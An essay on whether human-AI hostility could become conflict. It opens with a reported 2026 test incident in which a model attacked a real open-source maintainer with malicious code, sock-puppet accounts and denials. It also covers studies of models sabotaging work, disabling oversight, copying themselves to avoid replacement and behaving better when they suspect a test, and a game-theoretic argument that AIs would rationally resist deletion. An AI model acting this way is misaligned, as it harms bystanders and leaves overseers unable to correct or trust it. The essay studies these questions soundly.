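Some existing AI systems have a record of overstepping limits. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people or organisations.

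In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the attempt lasted 34 hours. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer rejected the code. Neither he nor his project had any connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

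Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They took the summary Mythos 5 was working from just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly about the attack. With about four additions, it usually said, when asked, that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope. But in the simulation, it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

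Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers have such files. Every clearly invalid justification the researchers found supported the conclusion that he was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to finish the task, though they had to rely largely on what the model wrote about itself.

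In Rai and colleagues' experiments, people who imagined hurting a stranger for money similarly rated him as having less of a mind. There is no sign that Mythos 5 attacked the maintainer because he was human, so the incident supports the fear of an agent that disregards bystanders more than the fear of a hostile rival group.

Hanson can point out that the testers discovered the problem and a person stopped the attack. He had written in 2023 that AI companies and their customers would mostly suffer the harm from such mistakes themselves, so they had good reason to test their systems. But the maintainer was neither an AI company nor a customer, and he and his users would have suffered if the attack had succeeded. Hanson did suggest extending liability law to failures that hurt outsiders.

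### Judging other AI systems by Mythos 5

Someone who now distrusts every AI agent because of Mythos 5 may be engaging in statistical discrimination, or judging an individual by its group. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
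|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates average about 14%. Someone who knew only that an agent used one of the eight models could reasonably start from that figure, but it is too high for six of them and far too low for the other two. Even models with similar names can differ widely, as Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are at opposite ends of the range. Knowing exactly which model an agent uses would remove most of the reason to judge it by the average.

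Still, six of the eight models attempted an attack at least once, so the problem isn't confined to one model or company. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models bypassed monitors or guardrails, most with no known harm. We can't tell from such a count how likely an agent is to misbehave unless we also know how often agents behaved well. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI gave a similar warning about six incidents it disclosed.

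In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had reviewed 9.2 million transcripts with possible signs of internet access and found nothing as severe as four incidents the company already knew about. The AISI incident was not one of those four. This suggests that such behaviour is rare overall, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model little reason to attack anyone.

### Copies of one model

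Two copies of Mythos 5 start out identical, whereas two people from the same ethnic group have different upbringings, characters and histories. Using one copy's behaviour to predict another's is therefore more like predicting what a person will do from her own past behaviour than from her neighbour's.

The evidence supports this up to a point. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, while three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. But in the original test, Mythos 5 stayed within the limits in 34 of 43 runs. Copies are most predictable when they face the same situation, and the replays began after many of the steps toward the attack had already been taken. Järviniemi and colleagues have no evidence about how their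 results would carry over to tasks other than hacking exercises.

Some caution is also more reasonable toward AI systems than toward people because AI systems can be copied. If 10,000 human contractors each have a 1% chance of doing something dangerous, about 100 will probably do it, at different times and places. If 10,000 copies of one model share a flaw, nearly all of them could fail at once when a situation triggers it.

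A good worker who loses a job because of her group's average loses it because of what other people did. An identical copy of an AI system would probably have behaved as the first one did in the same situation, so it has less of a complaint about being judged by the first. Its complaint is stronger if the copies have accumulated different memories or received different instructions. This doesn't justify distrusting Opus 5.5 because of Mythos 5, since they are different models.

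### When good behaviour doesn't reassure

Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1% in these exercises. But Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement in newer Anthropic models comes from better values, because those models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as people intend), and a model may behave better when it suspects this. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of runs.

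GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but this is less reassuring because the reasons it gave were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. GPT-6 Astra's results may overstate its willingness to attack. It stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if it had thought the targets were real.

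Hanson could object that if people count bad behaviour against an AI and dismiss good behaviour as an act, nothing it does can earn their trust. Members of distrusted human groups have often faced the same treatment. Carlsmith's side could answer that a dangerous agent clever enough to recognise a test would behave well in it, so passing is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

Both points are sound, and the way to respect them is to say in advance what evidence would count. Good behaviour is more informative in ordinary work, which looks less like a test, or when researchers can examine the model's internal workings as well as its output. Someone who would relax the restrictions on Opus 5.5 after enough evidence of that kind is being cautious. Hanson's description better fits someone who can't name any evidence that would change their mind.

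## Conditions under which hostility could become conflict

A person may never harm an AI system, even if no evidence could persuade them to trust one. Similarly, people who dislike another human group mostly avoid it, complain about it or vote against its interests, and rarely attack its members. Researchers who study human conflict try to explain why hostility sometimes leads to attacks.

### Robbers Cave and realistic conflict theory

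In the summer of 1954, Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues ran a camp for 22 boys, aged about 11, at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. The boys were strangers to each other. They arrived in two groups, which lived apart for about a week and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war and other contests, with medals and pocket knives for the winners and nothing for the losers. Within days the boys were burning flags, raiding each other's cabins and fighting.

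The two groups of boys became less hostile when they faced problems that neither group could solve alone. Shared meals and films hadn't had that effect. The camp's water supply failed, and a truck that was meant to fetch food wouldn't start until both groups pulled it with a rope. The staff had arranged both problems. By the end, most of the boys wanted to travel home on the same bus.

The study became the best-known support for realistic conflict theory. According to this theory, groups become hostile when one can get what it wants only at the other's expense, and friendlier when each needs the other. "Realistic" means that the groups' interests really clash, as they did when only one group could win the knives.

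Sherif's evidence has several weaknesses. The boys were all white, Protestant and middle-class, and there was no comparison camp without a tournament. They began to resent the other group as soon as they learned of it, before the tournament, so competition for prizes can't explain all of their hostility. The staff also adjusted some scores to keep the contest close. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a camp that Sherif ran and abandoned the year before this one. The boys there had made friends before the staff divided them. When the staff tried to stir up trouble between the groups, the boys began to suspect the staff instead of each other. Competition evidently doesn't always turn groups against each other, especially if their members are already friends.

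De Dreu, Gross and Romano (2023), in *Group formation and the evolution of human social organization*, also think that relations between groups depend on whether their interests clash, but they add how often the groups meet:

| How the groups' interests relate | Little contact | Frequent contact |
|---|---|---|
| One gains what the other loses | Coexistence | Polarisation or conflict |
| Partly shared, partly opposed | Coexistence | Negotiated exchange |
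| Both gain together | Coexistence | Merging into a larger group |

One example is the Bandkeramik, a farming culture that spread across central and western Europe between about 5600 and 4900 BC. For most of that time, its villages lived in peace and probably traded with each other. Organised violence became more common later, possibly because a growing population and a harsher climate left less food for each village.

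People deal with AI systems every day, so they can't rely on distance to prevent conflict. If the theory extends to machines, whether hostility turns into conflict should depend mainly on how much the two sides' interests clash.

### From dislike to violence

Even when interests clash, a person who commits violence usually risks more than they stand to gain. A boy who raids the other cabin may get hurt, while his whole group enjoys the revenge, so each boy would rather someone else went. A group therefore needs some way to get its members to take part.

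*Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments in which groups could spend money on attacking each other. Members contributed more to attacks when they had gone through a bonding ritual, or when they could punish those who held back. In other experiments, participants elected leaders who had been willing to harm the other group.

Scarcity also led to more aggression. When members risked losing any money they hadn't invested, they attacked harder and more successfully. The risk made people feel stressed, but it also made investing cheaper, so stress may not be the whole explanation. However, defence should have become cheaper too, and spending on it did not rise.

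Groups seem to attack more often out of fear than out of spite, so a group can attack another without hating it. The review describes experiments by Mifune and colleagues in which small groups made pre-emptive strikes mostly out of fear of the other group. Ying and colleagues found that people punished another group more readily when they felt threatened by it.

### Why groups fight when a deal would cost less

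War destroys things that both sides want, so they could usually do better by agreeing to divide them. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example in which a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40%, such as 45% and 55%.

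*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why wars happen. Fearon argued that rational states fight mainly because of private information and because they can't commit to agreements.

Private information matters because each side knows its own strength and resolve better than its opponent does, and may gain by exaggerating them. Suppose both sides in Salib and Goldstein's example think they have an 80% chance of winning. Each then expects 64% of the total from a war, and no split can give both that much.

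A deal can also fail when both sides know the odds. Suppose they are evenly matched today, but next year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. The weaker side could then expect only 8% from a war, so the stronger one could demand up to 92% without fighting. The side that is growing stronger could promise now not to do this, but nobody could enforce even a sincere promise. The other side may therefore prefer to fight today, while it can still expect 40%.

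Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that preventive wars of this kind share a mechanism with pre-emptive attacks, in which a side strikes because going first gives it an advantage. He also thinks that private information is often a poor explanation for long wars. That seems right, since each side should soon learn from the fighting how strong the other is.

### A security dilemma with numbers

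Pre-emptive attacks are the main danger in a security dilemma, a situation in which each side's steps to protect itself make the other feel less safe. If one side buys weapons for defence, the other can't be sure what they are for, and may buy weapons too. Suppose each side can either hold back or attack, and that these are the results for you:

| | The other side holds back | The other side attacks |
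|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You attack | 7 | 3 |

The results for the other side are the same with the roles reversed. Both sides like peace best, so neither has a reason to attack if it trusts the other completely.

Let p be the chance that the other side attacks. Holding back gives you 10 × (1 − p) on average. Attacking gives you 7 × (1 − p) + 3 × p, which is 7 − 4p. The two are equal when p is 50%. If p is higher, you do better by attacking, even though you would prefer peace.

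The threshold is lower if being caught unprepared is worse. If it leaves you with −10 instead of 0, holding back gives you 10 − 20p on average, and attacking becomes the better choice once p passes 3/16, or about 19%.

Prejudice can start a war by raising your estimate of p, the chance that the other group will attack. Suppose the evidence points to a 15% chance, but you estimate 25% because you think of the other group as treacherous. If the threshold for attacking is 19%, you attack when you should have held back. In Imagawa and colleagues' stag hunt game, which has a similar structure, group bias was also associated with different expectations.

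You may also fear that the other side will attack because it is afraid of you. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that it is hostile, and a 10% chance that it will attack out of fear if it isn't. The total chance of attack is 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%, which is just over the threshold. The other side can reason about you in the same way. Open prejudice makes this worse, because it gives the other side a reason to expect an attack.

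Hatred can also lower the threshold. If you would enjoy the other side's defeat so much that a successful first strike was worth 9 to you instead of 7, attacking would be the better choice in the original table once p passed 25%.

These numbers are invented, and real groups have more than two options. They can make peace easier to keep by sending inspectors, building walls that are useless for attack, or keeping enough forces to hit back after a first strike.

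### What AI systems would need

For hostility to become conflict, AI systems would need lasting goals, the means to act on them, and knowledge of how people treat them. A delivery robot that someone has kicked over isn't in a security dilemma, because it can't plan an attack.

An agent whose goal disappears when its task ends has little reason to protect itself beyond that task. Salib and Goldstein cite two studies in which models learned that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models put subtle mistakes into their work, tried to disable oversight or tried to copy themselves to another server. In at least one of the studies, they did this to serve goals the researchers had given them for the test. The studies therefore show that a model may protect a goal, but they don't show that it keeps the goal from one task to the next. Agents now often finish software tasks that would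 take a skilled person a day or more, so they can pursue a goal for longer than earlier systems could.

As for means, Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by power. They class today's systems as low-power, meaning that people can reliably control them. High-power systems could defeat humanity at almost no risk to themselves. Moderate-power systems might win or lose a conflict, so they would have to choose whether to fight. Claude Mythos 5 kept up its attack on a software project for many hours in July, but a single maintainer was able to stop it.

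Current models know that they are AI systems, and they can read about people vandalising robots. For this to provoke them, they would also need goals that the vandalism threatens, or some loyalty to other machines, which the tests of AI agents haven't found. An AI system might not mind insults but have a goal it couldn't reach if someone switched it off or retrained it. It would then have a reason to fight anyone about to do so, however polite, but not a user who was merely rude.

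### Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that humans and AIs could go to war without any prejudice on either side. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. If a company's goals overlap by 40% with its system's and would overlap by 80% with a replacement's, the company has good reason to delete or retrain the system. Either would stop the system from achieving its goals, so it has good reason to resist. If it resists, police and governments will side with the company. Each side should therefore expect the other to attack, and should try to disable it permanently.

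They represent this with the following payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so each side does better by attacking even if it is certain that the other won't attack (5,000 compared with 3,000). More trust therefore can't prevent a war here, as it could in a security dilemma. If Salib and Goldstein are right about the payoffs, ending all prejudice against AI would not bring peace.

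They first consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted. AIs would still have to work for their owners, but would lose less by obeying. Suppose obedience then gave AIs 1,500 and humans 3,500. AIs would prefer this to a war worth 1,000, and humans would prefer it to the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give AIs more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000. AIs might also doubt that humans would respect the right, because doing so would cost humans money.

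Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, all of which corporations already have. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, which would leave both sides better off. A court could enforce that contract but not a peace treaty between humans and AIs, since whoever won a war could ignore the treaty. The two sides could also trade again the next day.

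In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. If both sides expect to keep trading, peace is the better choice.

Group bias could weaken this incentive. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, players labelled AI earned about 10% less in mixed groups than players in all-human groups did. If AIs lost 10% of their gains from every trade, they would need 1,852 trades instead of 1,667 to reach the same point. A loss of that size would only delay the benefits of peace. The incentive would weaken much more if people refused to trade with AIs at all or to enforce their contracts.

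Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war would be possible even with these rights. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side wants peace as long as the other does. Suppose lasting trade is worth 10,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. Attacking is then the better choice only if the chance of being attacked is above about 83%. If trade is worth 6,000, the threshold is 50%. So trust matters once the two sides can trade, and prejudice could then make the difference between peace and war. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would itself help, because it would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

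They also cite evidence that trade makes human groups more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. Groups that already get along may trade more, but a randomised trial in Israel avoids this problem. Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Trading these shares is very different from trading with a machine, but the trial shows that a financial stake can change how people vote on a conflict.

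### Objections to the argument

The calculation treats a distant trade as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades are needed before peace is worth more than attacking. That is true only if future trades are worth nearly as much as present ones. If every trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, each side can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, which is less than a one-sided attack is worth. The chance would have to be below 0.06% for trading to be worth more. Larger trades would raise that threshold, so a lot depends on how much humans have to offer.

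Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could still have something useful to sell even to AIs that are better at everything. Suppose an AI can earn $1,000 an hour from research, and can do in one hour maintenance that takes a person five. If it pays the person less than $1,000 for the maintenance, it gains, because it can spend the hour on research. But this works only while computing power is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would pay the person at most $5 for all five hours of work. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could stop protecting humans, for example if AIs came to want the energy that humans need to live.

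AIs might also use the money they earned to prepare for war. Salib and Goldstein answer that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay the war. This answer relies on their assumption that the two sides start in a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of war without rights were only 10%, giving AIs the means to buy weapons could easily raise it. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from buying weapons, or from improving their own abilities without human oversight. They point out that courts could punish an AI that had property to lose.

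Another proposal is for humans to build a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. This might deter AIs from attacking, but they could also see it as preparation for an attack by humans, another example of the security dilemma.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) is less optimistic about promises. He argues that rapid jumps in AI abilities would make it hard for either side to commit to a deal. In the earlier example, one side fought because it expected to be weaker a year later. Humans could be in that position with every new generation of models. He also thinks each side would often misjudge the other's strength, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to see how they work.

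Filan (2025), in *44*, a podcast interview with Salib, asked whether reputation could substitute for contracts, since customers rarely sue a company that cheats them but can warn others. Salib replied that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other often. It also depends partly on the law. Under current law, a company could empty its AI system's digital wallet, and the AI would have no legal way to get the money back.

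The model also treats all humans as one player and all AIs as another. Salib and Goldstein think this could be realistic for AIs if the first powerful system consists of many copies with the same goals. But AI systems could instead be loyal to rival companies or countries, and then a war would have humans and AIs on each side.

Public opinion may be the biggest practical obstacle to giving AI systems more autonomy. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues for giving AI agents the autonomy they ask for and eventually many of the rights of human adults, but concedes that the idea seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

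### People against AI systems

Some of the conditions for this conflict already exist. Many people are afraid of AI, and neither side can make a promise the other can rely on. A company can delete a model regardless of what its staff have told the model, and a model that behaves well in tests may be doing so because it suspects it is being tested.

AI systems only partly compete with people, because they can do people's jobs but their owners collect the earnings. They also don't form an organised group with lasting goals of its own and enough power to fight for them. This could change within a few years, as AI companies are trying to build more capable agents that can work toward a goal for longer.

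Fear is probably more likely than everyday prejudice to turn hostility into conflict. The Americans who exploited AI players in Karpus and colleagues' games weren't acting out of fear, since they had mostly expected the AI to cooperate. People might see much more danger in an AI system that controlled weapons or a power grid.

Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they improve, making AI systems more similar to humans, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. Better measurement would help even if nobody grants AI rights, because it would make both sides' estimates more accurate. It is less certain that similarity would help, since people in experiments found very human-like robots more threatening.

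### People against the companies

People who oppose AI companies already have lasting goals, ways to act and knowledge of how the companies treat them. They also compete with the companies over things that matter to them, such as wages and pavement space. Some have organised, like the Chicago residents who signed a petition against delivery robots.

However, courts can usually hold both sides to their promises. A city can withdraw a company's permit or make it pay for damage, and a union can sue over a broken agreement. Neither side has much reason to fear a surprise physical attack that it could prevent only by attacking first. Under these conditions, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns are much more likely than organised violence, although scattered attacks on robots will probably continue.

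This could change if people came to believe that companies were beyond the control of courts and voters. How the gains from AI are divided would also matter. The Rattlers and the Eagles fought over prizes that only one group could win. Workers who keep a share of what a machine earns have some reason to want it to work.

### People against each other over AI rights

A conflict over AI rights could arise even if AI systems had no goals, power or feelings. It would be enough for some people to believe strongly that AI systems can suffer, and for others to believe that protecting them would be expensive or dangerous.

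People on both sides could have strong motives. Someone who talks to an AI companion every day may come to see it as a friend and be outraged if its maker deletes it. A company whose AI workers gained the right to keep their earnings could lose a lot of money. People worried about AI safety might see rights as a step toward losing control, while supporters of AI welfare might see constant monitoring as cruel.

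The American Civil War shows how a dispute over rights can turn into a war when it also threatens wealth and power. Slave owners stood to lose much of their property, and the end of slavery later gave some states a Black majority among voters. Enslaved people were plainly people, whereas nobody knows whether any AI system can feel. Even so, the owners of AI systems could have similar interests at stake, and AI systems that could vote and copy themselves might soon outnumber human voters.

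Slavery also divided the United States by region, so each side had state governments behind it and soon an army. Opinions about AI rights don't divide Americans by region today. Sentience Institute found considerable support for legal rights for sentient AI, but Clearer Thinking found little worry about AI suffering, which suggests that few people care enough yet to organise. Supporters and opponents of AI rights might also both support a ban on building sentient AI.

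Disagreement could intensify if AI systems that seemed to feel were common. Experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed in 2025 expected that within ten years of the first digital minds (computer systems with the capacity for welfare), about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for them and about a third would support civil rights. If the experts are right, neither side would be a small minority. The disagreement would be especially dangerous if each political party adopted one side, since the parties already have money, leaders and loyal members.

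The two sides might also find it hard to trust a compromise. Someone who would otherwise support a ban on cruelty to AI systems may oppose it if she expects it to lead to AI systems getting the right to vote, because a large new group of voters could then block any attempt to take that right away. Supporters could offer a constitutional amendment limiting the vote to humans, which would reassure some opponents, but a later majority could repeal it.
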